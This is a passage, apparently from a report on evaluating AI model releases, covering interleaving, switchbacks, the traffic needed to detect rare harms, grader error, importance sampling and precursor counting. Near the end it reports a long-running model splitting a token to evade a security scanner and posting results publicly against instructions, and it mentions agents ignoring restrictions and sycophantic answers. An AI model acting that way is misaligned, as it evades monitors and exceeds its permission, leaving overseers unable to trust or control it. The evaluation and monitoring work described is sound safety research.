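Bi and colleagues found interleaving 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar power. Airbnb also tested a ranking that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to give a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the loss of bookings from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic.

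Airbnb compared interleaving with A/B tests on 29 changes, and the results pointed in the same direction 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be chance errors in the A/B tests. Airbnb uses interleaving to choose which changes go on to an A/B test.

Interleaved comparisons need less data than A/B tests largely because they remove differences between people. Suppose users rate answers from 0 to 100, and Maria gives most answers about 90 while Ben gives most about 50, whichever model wrote them. In an A/B test, a model that happens to get more users like Maria will look better than it is. If each person rates both models, the developer can subtract one rating from the other, and the person's generosity cancels out.

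Let ρ be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. Assume that the gap between the models is about the same for everyone, and that each person gives one rating in the A/B test but one for each model in the paired test. Then

(people needed for the A/B test) / (people needed for the paired test) = 2 / (1 − ρ)

If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points between people and 5 points within a person, ρ = 400/425 ≈ 0.94. The A/B test then needs 34 times as many people as the interleaved comparison.

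The same formula shows why the saving applies mainly to preference. Most people can choose between two answers, and their tastes and standards differ in lasting ways. But if a model falsely claims to have checked something in 0.3% of conversations, most people will see no false claims from either model. If the false claims are spread randomly across users, ρ is 0 and the ratio falls to 2, a gain that comes only from each person supplying two measurements. Amazon and Airbnb got their large savings on purchases and bookings, which depend on what people want.

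### Ways to mix two models in an assistant

An assistant can't merge two written answers as easily as a search engine can merge two rankings, which can go unnoticed because the result still looks like an ordinary list. The table shows what developers can do instead.

| Design | What the developer assigns | What the developer measures | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers side by side | The order of the two answers to a message | Which answer the user picks | How often people prefer the candidate when they can see both |
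| Random model for each message | Each message to one model | Ratings, follow-up questions or graded faults for that answer | The effect of one answer in a conversation that both models helped to write |
| Random model for each conversation | Each conversation to one model | The same outcomes over the whole conversation | The effect of one conversation on people who use both models |
| Switchback | Each period of time to one model | The average outcome in each period | The effect of switching a whole group together for that long |

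### What a side-by-side choice measures

Chatbot Arena, a public site, collects votes from people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *DSArena* (2026) extends the idea to complete data-analysis reports and records the reasons for each vote. Companies also run such comparisons inside their products. Google, for example, tells users of AI Studio, its tool for trying out its models, that they may occasionally be asked to choose between two answers.

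*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions of the same code as they work. The extension randomises their order and waits until both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage from appearing first. Some programmers may still accept the first completion without reading the second, so *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used only the records in which the programmer had chosen the second.

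Showing two answers also reveals that a test is under way. Radlinski and Craswell made this objection to side-by-side search results, which require an interface that people don't normally use. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user quotes ChatGPT's notice, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", and reports deleting the chat whenever it appears. One complaint doesn't show how common this is. But if impatient users tend to leave, the votes will come from patient users, who may also read more carefully than usual because someone has asked them to judge.

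A vote can favour the more flattering answer, though the evidence is mixed. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

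*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than the baseline. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, but not because it flattered them more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the winning answers in large collections of votes were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

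These results are compatible if people like some flattery but already get about as much as they want from commercial assistants. A slightly more flattering candidate might win or lose the vote, depending on how flattering the current model already is. Either way, the developer needs a grader to measure sycophancy separately.

A side-by-side test is even less suitable for measuring harm. Suppose Maria asks whether she can take two medicines together and sees two answers, a mistaken yes from the candidate model and a question about her doses from the current one. She notices the disagreement and rings her pharmacist. In ordinary use she would have seen only the false reassurance and might have taken the tablets, so the test has protected her from the harm the developer wants to measure. If she takes them anyway, nobody can tell which answer influenced her.

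The comparison can also make a careful model look worse than it would on its own. Airbnb tested a ranking designed to improve a second goal without reducing bookings. The ranking lost badly when its listings were interleaved with ones that people were more likely to book, but bookings didn't change in the A/B test, where people saw only its list. Similarly, Maria may be irritated by a question about doses when a confident "yes" appears next to it, but answer it without complaint when she sees it alone.

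### Choosing a model at random for each message or conversation

When a developer randomly assigns a model to each message, the user sees one answer at a time, so the product looks normal. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a chat service that did this as a product feature, picking one of three small models at random to write each reply. In A/B tests, the mixture achieved better engagement and retention than the much larger model behind ChatGPT, but these results couldn't show which of the three models was responsible.

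Each model also reads what the others have written. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much this matters. They had model *A* write every answer in a conversation except the last, which model *B* wrote, and compared *B*'s score with its score when it had written the whole conversation:

effect of the switch = score(*A* then *B*) − score(*B* throughout)

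The experiment covered every pairing of nine models, with one model continuing conversations in which the other had written the earlier answers. It used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In one benchmark, users add instructions about things like length and format over three turns, and the final answer must satisfy all of them. GPT-5-nano succeeded about 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier answers, probably because it continued in a format that already met the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded nearly 8 points less often when it followed GPT-5-nano. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 showed a significant change at the 5% level, compared with about four expected by chance.

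The benchmarks show that a model can perform differently in a mixed conversation than it does alone. They tested following instructions and answering questions about a text, so they don't show how much switching changes misbehaviour. If the developer picks a model by coin toss for each message, the candidate will write all of the first four answers in only one conversation in 16. The developer can learn little from the other 15 about long conversations after a full rollout, when the candidate will write every answer.

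Assigning each whole conversation to one model solves this problem. If Maria has 20 conversations in a month, about ten will go to each model, and the developer can compare the models' false-claim rates in her conversations. To stop the heaviest users from dominating the result, the developer can calculate the difference for each person and then average across people.

But Maria's conversations aren't fully separate. If the assistant has a memory, the candidate may use facts that she gave the current model. Airbnb had a similar problem in a related test, where two rankings used the same record of a user's recent activity. The ranking that made better use of this record benefited from activity that the other had prompted. Maria may also carry habits from one model to the next.

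### Alternating models over time

In a switchback, the developer repeatedly switches a whole group between two models and compares the average outcome during each model's periods. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) traces an early use to a 1941 study that alternated each dairy cow's diet and measured its milk.

A switchback, in which all users alternate between the current model and the candidate at the same times, suits a company whose staff share what the assistant writes. If Maria and Ben both have the candidate on Tuesday, and Ben relies on a summary that Maria's assistant wrote that morning, Tuesday's results include the effect of sharing the candidate's output. An A/B test that gave them different models would make this effect harder to measure, because Ben's results would reflect both models.

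The unit is now a day, so even 10,000 conversations on Tuesday count as one observation of the candidate, because they all share Tuesday's news, deadlines and server faults. If the test lasts 14 days and the developer randomly picks seven for the candidate, there are 3,432 possible schedules. The probability that complaints would be higher on every candidate day than on any current-model day by chance alone is therefore 1 in 3,432. A large, immediate fault could produce this pattern, but a small rise in complaints would not stand out from the ordinary differences between days.

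Shorter periods give more observations but leave less time for the previous model's effects to fade. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as central to the design. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) shows how to gain statistical power by switching many units, each on its own schedule. For an assistant, the developer could give 50 customer organisations different schedules, so that on any day about half had the candidate. Problems on a particular day would then affect both models' results.

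Some products shouldn't switch users back and forth between models at all. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against the design when past assignments have strong lasting effects, when switching is expensive or disruptive, or when the system changes rapidly. The first two conditions may apply to an assistant that people rely on for company, because its users could find repeated changes of personality upsetting.

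### Why agents need separate copies of their environment

Each agent changes the environment the next one works in. If two coding agents share a folder and the first deletes a test, we can't tell whether the second would have kept it. If both try to move Maria's pharmacy appointment, the second will find it already moved, or she may end up with two appointments.

Switching agents halfway through a task doesn't give a clean comparison either. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had one model start a programming task, then had either the same model or a different one continue from the same point. Each continuation ran in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, where the software first repeated all the earlier actions. When the switch came early, the different model's first action departed from the original sequence in 74% to 77% of cases. The same model's first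 action did so in 6% to 35%, because identical settings don't always produce identical output.

Changing the model altered 61% to 94% of later actions, depending on when the switch happened and whether the new model was the stronger one. The experiment used two small models that solved at most 3% of the tasks, so these percentages may not hold for today's agents. But any agent that acts on the results of its earlier actions can diverge in this way, because once two agents act differently, they no longer face the same situation.

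People can compare agents fairly when each agent works on a separate copy. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 comparisons from Code Arena, where two anonymous agents each build a website from the same request and the user votes for one. The data also include a record of each agent's actions. These records matter for safety because a user may vote for an attractive website without knowing that the agent ignored a restriction while building it. A grader can read both records to check for this.

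Copies work less well when a task affects things outside the developer's control. The developer can copy a folder of code but not Maria's pharmacy, and an email that one agent sends will reach its recipient even if Maria prefers the other agent's work. As in a shadow deployment, the developer would have to block or simulate such actions, and the test would then miss whatever the agents would have done after a real reply.

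### Grading both answers to the same message

The best safety use of interleaving is to have a grader label both answers to the same message without knowing which model wrote which. In the earlier shadow deployment example, the candidate made 45 false claims in 10,000 answers and the current model made 35. Both models made false claims on 30 of the same messages. In an unpaired test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 26% of the time. A paired test sets aside the 30 shared messages and compares the candidate's remaining 15 false claims with the current model's 5, a difference that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. An unpaired test would need about four times as many conversations to estimate the difference equally well.

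This saving is far smaller than the factor of 50 or 60 for search, and it depends on the two models failing on the same messages. If their failures are unrelated, few cancel out and pairing hardly helps. The fault also has to be common enough to appear in the sample, and visible in the answer. False claims to have checked something, invented facts and needless requests for confirmation all qualify, but a user's dependence on the model, which grows over months, doesn't.

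A shadow deployment can supply the same pairs without showing anyone the candidate's answers, so it is safer when the developer needs only the labels. Live pairs also record which answer the user preferred. Among the 20 pairs in which only one answer contains a false claim, the developer can count how often users picked the false one. If they picked it in 14, users would be rewarding the fault that the grader is meant to detect.

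Comparing models on the same messages does not show how people change what they ask for when a model improves. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which 100 users of each model first ask for help with a routine email. Both models produce a usable email 90% of the time, but the candidate model's emails are more often excellent, so more of its users then trust it with a difficult one. The candidate succeeds on 70% of difficult emails, compared with 30% for the current model. But its success rate across both requests is 81%, compared with 87% for the current model, because most of its users' second requests are difficult, while most of the current model's are routine.

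Grading both models on the same emails would show that the candidate is at least as good on each kind, while an A/B test would show that its users see more failures, and both results would be correct. The same could happen with misbehaviour if a more capable assistant makes fewer false claims on every topic but attracts more questions about medicines. Li therefore recommends reporting what each model's users asked for alongside its results on each kind of task.

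## How much traffic a rare harm requires

If a candidate model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 messages on average, a developer who tests it on 100,000 messages has about a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Testing it on 300,000 messages lowers that chance to about 5%. In general, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate of dangerous answers per message.

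The same formula gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test. The developer looks for the *p* at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300,000 clean messages, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 in 100,000, though the true rate may be far lower or zero. The rule holds only if the grader recognises every dangerous answer. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3.75/*n*, and the developer needs 375,000 clean messages to reach the same limit of 1 in 100,000.

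The rule also applies to the uneventful weeks after OpenAI restored access to its long-running model. If staff ran 3,000 sessions in that time without a serious evasion, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

### Detecting that one model is worse

Seeing one case doesn't show that the candidate is worse than the current model. Suppose the current model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 messages and the developer wants to notice if the candidate does so twice as often. For rare events with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each model needs roughly

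*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

messages. The 1.96 comes from testing at the two-sided 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 2.4 million messages per model, which should contain about 24 dangerous answers from the current model and 47 from the candidate.

Detecting a doubling takes about 24 cases from the current model however rare the harm is, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times the traffic. Smaller changes take much more traffic to detect. A rise from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 messages takes nearly 8 million messages per model. In a canary release, where most users still have the current model, a very large control group can reduce the number of messages needed from the candidate by up to a third.

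Few published comparisons are this large. Williams and colleagues' study of OpenAI's replays found that bad answers about self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. The study had about 200,000 conversations with the older model and 700,000 with the newer one, so the rates reflect roughly 10 cases and at most 26. Chance could easily produce such a difference, and reliably detecting a real change of that size would take about 4 million answers per model. Some of the smaller rises and falls that the replays failed to predict may therefore not have been real.

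### How grader errors multiply the traffic

The 2.4 million figure holds only if the grader is perfect. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, which would be a good result for many classifiers. In 100,000 messages from the current model, it flags an average of 0.8 dangerous answers and 100 harmless ones. In the same number from the candidate, it flags 1.6 dangerous answers and 100 harmless ones. The developer then has to distinguish 100.8 flags per 100,000 messages from 101.6, which takes about 250 million messages per model.

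Most of this hundredfold increase comes from random variation in false flags, which raises the requirement by a factor of about 67, while missed cases raise it by a factor of about 1.6. For a rare harm, false flags are therefore a bigger concern than missed cases, unless the grader misses nearly every case.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

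Human review can remove most of the need for extra traffic. If people read every flagged answer and always judge it correctly, the requirement falls from 250 million messages per model to 2.9 million, and they have to read only about 6,000 answers in total. If they wrongly confirm one false flag in 20, the requirement rises to about 15 million. Some errors are likely, because even experts disagree about what counts as a bad answer. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge responses in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

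The table shows how long each task would take for the assistant with a million users, if each user sends 20 messages a week.

| Task | Messages per model | Time with 1% of users on each model | Time with half of users on each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a 95% chance of seeing one case | 300,000 | 11 days | 5 hours |
| Detect a doubling with a perfect grader | 2.4 million | 12 weeks | 2 days |
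| Detect a doubling with the imperfect grader and perfect human review | 2.9 million | 15 weeks | 2 days |
| Detect a doubling with the imperfect grader alone | 250 million | 24 years | 25 weeks |

More traffic can't correct for a grader that treats the two models differently, and with a rare harm even a tiny difference matters. Suppose the candidate writes longer answers, and the grader wrongly flags 1.01 of them per 1,000 instead of 1.00. That adds one false flag per 100,000 messages, slightly more than the 0.8 flags that a real doubling of the harm would add. The developer could then find a highly statistically significant increase in flags even though the harm hadn't changed. People would have to read a sample of flagged answers from both models to discover the cause.

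### Messages from the same person

The calculations so far treat every message as independent, but dangerous answers tend to cluster. A user who is losing touch with reality may discuss the same delusion all week, and a model that encourages it once will probably do so again. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the required number of messages by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

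Here *m* is the number of messages per user, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one user's messages are. The value of ρ is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than outcomes from different users, and 1 if all of a user's messages have the same outcome.

For a rare harm, the design effect is roughly the number of harmful answers each affected user receives. If every affected user receives five dangerous answers in 20 messages, ρ is about 0.21 and the design effect is 5. Detecting a doubling of the harm's rate then takes 12 million messages per model instead of 2.4 million, even with a perfect grader.

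Clustering matters less in a replay that draws messages at random from a huge service, because few users appear more than once. It matters a great deal in a canary release, which follows the same small group for weeks. If one person in 50,000 is susceptible to some harm, a group of 10,000 has an 18% chance of including anyone susceptible. Watching the group for longer gives the harm more time to appear in anyone who is susceptible, but doesn't add any susceptible people.

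### How often ChatGPT users are in crisis

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 that give a sense of how rare these situations are.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

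For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that all these initial estimates might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new rates but put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

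At the same rates, a canary group of 10,000 people would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 15 with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the current model handled one of seven people with psychosis or mania badly and the candidate handled two badly, nobody could tell whether the candidate was worse. An A/B test with 500,000 users per model would have about 350 people with signs of psychosis or mania in each group, which is enough to detect a large difference.

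These rates measure how often users are in trouble rather than how often the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues' graders found 5.2 bad answers about mental health per 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. Dividing this by the October figure for messages would not give the share of crises that the model handled badly, because the two studies differed in their models, users and category definitions.

The graders' rates help in judging the live experiments that showed no increase in bad answers about self-harm from GPT-5.3 Instant. If such answers occurred about five times in 100,000 messages, the experiments would have needed a perfect grader and nearly half a million messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling.

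### Grading the riskiest messages more often

A developer can reduce the work by grading answers where harm is most likely. Suppose a lightweight filter marks 1% of messages as risky, and 90% of dangerous answers occur in response to them. Among these messages, the current model's rate of dangerous answers is 90 per 100,000 instead of 1. With a perfect grader, the developer can detect a doubling of that rate by grading the answers to about 26,000 risky messages per model.

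But those 26,000 come from 2.6 million ordinary messages. In a live test, oversampling avoids almost all of the grading, but users must still send the candidate just as many messages. It helps more in a replay, where the developer can search a large store of old conversations for risky messages and then run the candidate on those. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions of their method.

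To estimate the overall rate, the developer must reweight the results:

overall rate = 0.01 × (rate among risky messages) + 0.99 × (rate among other messages)

The second term depends on messages that the filter classifies as safe. If the developer grades 100,000 of them and finds no failures, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3 per 100,000, three times the rate the developer is trying to measure. The developer must either grade many more or trust the filter. Trusting the filter is reasonable for a familiar harm such as help with suicide, but a new model may fail on messages that never caused trouble before.

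Developers often oversample without reweighting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests don't represent average use. In the October figures, an update to GPT-5 reduced the failure rate on the test of difficult mental-health conversations from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the test's failure rate fell by 61%, close to the 65% estimated in real traffic. The tests correctly showed improvement in both areas, but they didn't reliably show how large it was.

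### Importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe model

A harm can be rare because few people send the kind of message that provokes it, or because the model nearly always answers such messages safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second case.

They first asked five small open models to respond to 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of this risk.

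Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. The developer makes an unsafe version of the model, collects harmful answers from it, and counts each one only in proportion to how likely the real model was to write it:

estimated risk = average of [(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version)], counting harmless answers as zero

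Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing none. If the unsafe version gives the same answer half the time, 500 samples will contain about 250 harmful ones. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a case, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. In practice, many harmful answers are possible and their weights differ, so the estimate is less exact.

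The researchers built the unsafe version by measuring the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference to its activity as it wrote. They blended this version with the real model because the estimates become erratic when the two are too different. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

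Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance was 19% for the riskiest rewording. A developer therefore needs many versions of a request, preferably in users' own words.

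The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outsiders don't, and a reliable judge of harm. It also requires the unsafe version to fail in the same ways as the real model. If the unsafe version hardly ever writes the real model's typical harmful answer, the estimate will usually be much too low. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before responding, so they don't show how well the method works for agents.

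An estimate of zero may mean only that the method failed to find the dangerous inputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models for which they knew the true probabilities. A form of importance sampling that searches for dangerous inputs often found none for the rarest events and returned zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, avoided false zeros but tended to overestimate the risk. For a catastrophic harm, an overestimate is usually safer than a false zero.

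Another approach divides a rare event into several more common steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write extremely long answers. They kept the prompts that produced the longest answers, generated variations on them, and repeated the process. If each step keeps the top tenth, four steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method can need as few as 200 answers and doesn't require access to the weights. The researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with prompts drawn from an artificial distribution of word fragments. The resulting probabilities can help compare models, but the researchers warn that they don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

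### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also use the prompts it has tested to forecast how likely the worst untested prompt is to produce a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this approach from Anthropic, measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. It then examined how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

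They found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest prompt by a roughly constant factor below 1. The invented figures below use a factor of 0.75, so *p* rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, then to 10⁻⁴·⁵.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
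| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

Here the developer tests 1,000 prompts, finds that none is likely to cause harm in a single use, and still forecasts that a much riskier one will probably turn up among 100,000. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. Jones and colleagues transformed each prompt's probability of causing harm into a score, −log(−log *p*), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extended the line to make the forecast.

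They tested this on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main test of the riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts across all sample sizes and models were that close. The average error in that test was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

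In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than generating and grading many answers. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test with generated answers, they predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues' faster estimates make it unnecessary to rely on a single sentence. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they reliably predicted the highest risk among the other 70%.

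A canary release could supply the prompts for such a forecast. The developer could take 1,000 messages from it, have the candidate answer each one hundreds of times without showing the answers to anyone, and forecast the risk from the riskiest message among a million. This assumes that later messages will be like the early ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they aren't, and people who want to misuse a model change their prompts when the first ones fail. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and a forecast for a billion messages or more would have to extrapolate much further.

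### OpenAI's two detection limits

OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 messages (0.0005%) for its replays applies to measuring how often a behaviour occurs. For discovering new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations after release, Williams and colleagues registered a threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. This threshold is nearly six times as high because an audit has to find behaviour that nobody has described, while a grader measuring a known behaviour is given instructions for recognising it.

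The researchers calculated the threshold from three assumptions: a sample of about 700,000 answers, an audit that always notices a new behaviour if it appears at least ten times, and at most ten new kinds of behaviour. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour should appear about 20 times in the sample, and the probability that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With ten such behaviours, the probability of missing at least one is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

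The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit's assumptions hold, any new kind that existed was rarer than 1 in 35,000. The hardest assumption to accept is that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten examples, because the main evidence for it is the discovery of calculator hacking.

Even a perfect audit could miss a great deal of harm. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen 100 times a day, but a replay of a million messages would have less than a 10% chance of including at least one case.

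### Counting precursors of severe harm

Some harms are too severe for a developer to wait for even one case, let alone the 24 needed to detect a doubling. If a model contributes to a death once in ten million messages, an A/B test large enough to show that a new version doubles the rate would include about 70 deaths.

The developer can instead count precursors, which are less serious events that tend to come before the harm. Examples are an answer that encourages a delusion, or an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox. If one precursor in 100 leads to a death, precursors occur once in 100,000 messages, and the test needs 2.4 million messages per model instead of 235 million.

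To choose precursors, the developer needs some idea of how the harm would happen. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests algorithms that search for likely transcripts containing a given rare behaviour. Its examples include profanity and unexpected switches between languages, which are much easier to recognise than the steps leading to a catastrophe.

The bigger difficulty is that a precursor may not lead to harm equally often with both models:

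harm rate = (precursor rate) × (probability that a precursor leads to harm)

If the candidate encourages delusions half as often but users are three times as likely to act on what it says, harm rises by half even though the precursor count looks much better. A more persuasive model could easily have this effect. Something similar happened in medicine in the late 1980s, when doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

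Conversation logs alone can't establish the link between precursor and harm. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, and evidence of actual distortion in 0.048%. The second estimate has a narrow confidence interval, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but the interval covers only sampling error. Someone may act on Claude's advice, regret it later and never return to say so. The logs therefore miss an unknown amount of harm, which could differ between models.

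Some precursors become apparent only over several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for situations in which signs of risk emerge gradually. A grader that labels one message at a time may miss these precursors.

Blocked actions by agents are often better precursors, because the developer can see what the agent was trying to do. If it tried to delete a database but lacked permission, the harm that would have followed is fairly clear. But the number of blocked actions can fall either because the model has stopped trying or because it has found ways round the monitor, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split a token to get past a security scanner. To tell which, the developer has to examine some of the sessions the monitor didn't flag.

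## When one person's model affects other people

Suppose an A/B test puts Ben in the control group, so his assistant runs the current model, while his colleague Maria's assistant runs the candidate. If they work on the same documents, Ben still reads and builds on the candidate's output. Because of this interference, even a test with millions of users can give a precise but wrong estimate of a full rollout's effects.

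### Five ways one user's model can affect another

One person's model affects other people most directly through shared documents and code. OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, when it posted its results on GitHub against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it.

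One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The company Prime Intellect was evaluating Opus on the contest, and Opus found the submission, used its method and credited it. Anyone who took this entry as a measure of Opus's own ability would have credited Opus with a discovery made by OpenAI's model. The contestants copied a useful technique, but they could have copied a security flaw just as easily, and closing the original would not have removed the copies.

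Messages can carry a model's effects between the treatment and control groups. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of new reply buttons for Facebook stories, which viewers can answer with text or an emoji. The new design hid most emojis behind a single button, and viewers who had it sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. The people who posted the stories must have received fewer, but each of them heard from viewers in both groups. When Facebook assigned the design to individuals, it found no clear change in emoji replies received. Similarly, if a candidate model writes ruder emails, many of the people they upset may be in the control group.

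Agents can compete with each other. Suppose Maria's and Ben's assistants both try to book the last appointment at a clinic, and Maria's gets it because it runs the candidate model, which is faster. The test counts her gain and his loss as a difference between the models. After a full rollout, both assistants would be equally fast, and the clinic would have no more appointments than before.

Shared servers can hide a fault completely. Suppose the candidate runs so many searches that the search system slows down for everyone, and both models falsely claim to have checked a source whenever a search times out. False claims rise equally in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference. A shared cache of stored search results could have the same effect if the candidate's searches fill it with unreliable pages that the current model then reads.

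The developer may also update both models during the test using everyone's ratings. The current model's behaviour will then partly depend on how people responded to the candidate.

### A test that reports 1 when the answer is 5

A simple formula shows how large the error can be:

harm = *a* + *b* × (1 if the user has the candidate, otherwise 0) + *c* × (share of users who have the candidate)

Here *a* is the rate of harm when everyone has the current model, *b* is the effect of a user's own model, and *c* is the effect of everyone else's. Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, all per 100,000 messages.

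| Share of users with the candidate | Harm among candidate users | Harm among current-model users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 2.00 | – |
| 1% | 3.04 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 100% | 7.00 | – | – |

The A/B test shows a difference of 1 at every stage, because other people's use of the candidate harms both groups equally. But a full rollout raises the harm rate by 5, from 2 to 7. The only warning is that harm among current-model users doubles by the 50% stage, and a seasonal change in what people ask could also cause that.

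The test can also overstate the increase. If *b* = 5 and *c* = −4, it shows an increase of 5 when a full rollout would add only 1. If *b* = −1 and *c* = 4, even the direction is wrong, because the candidate looks safer by 1 when a full rollout would add 3. This could happen if an agent protects its own user in ways that harm other people, for example by negotiating more ruthlessly.

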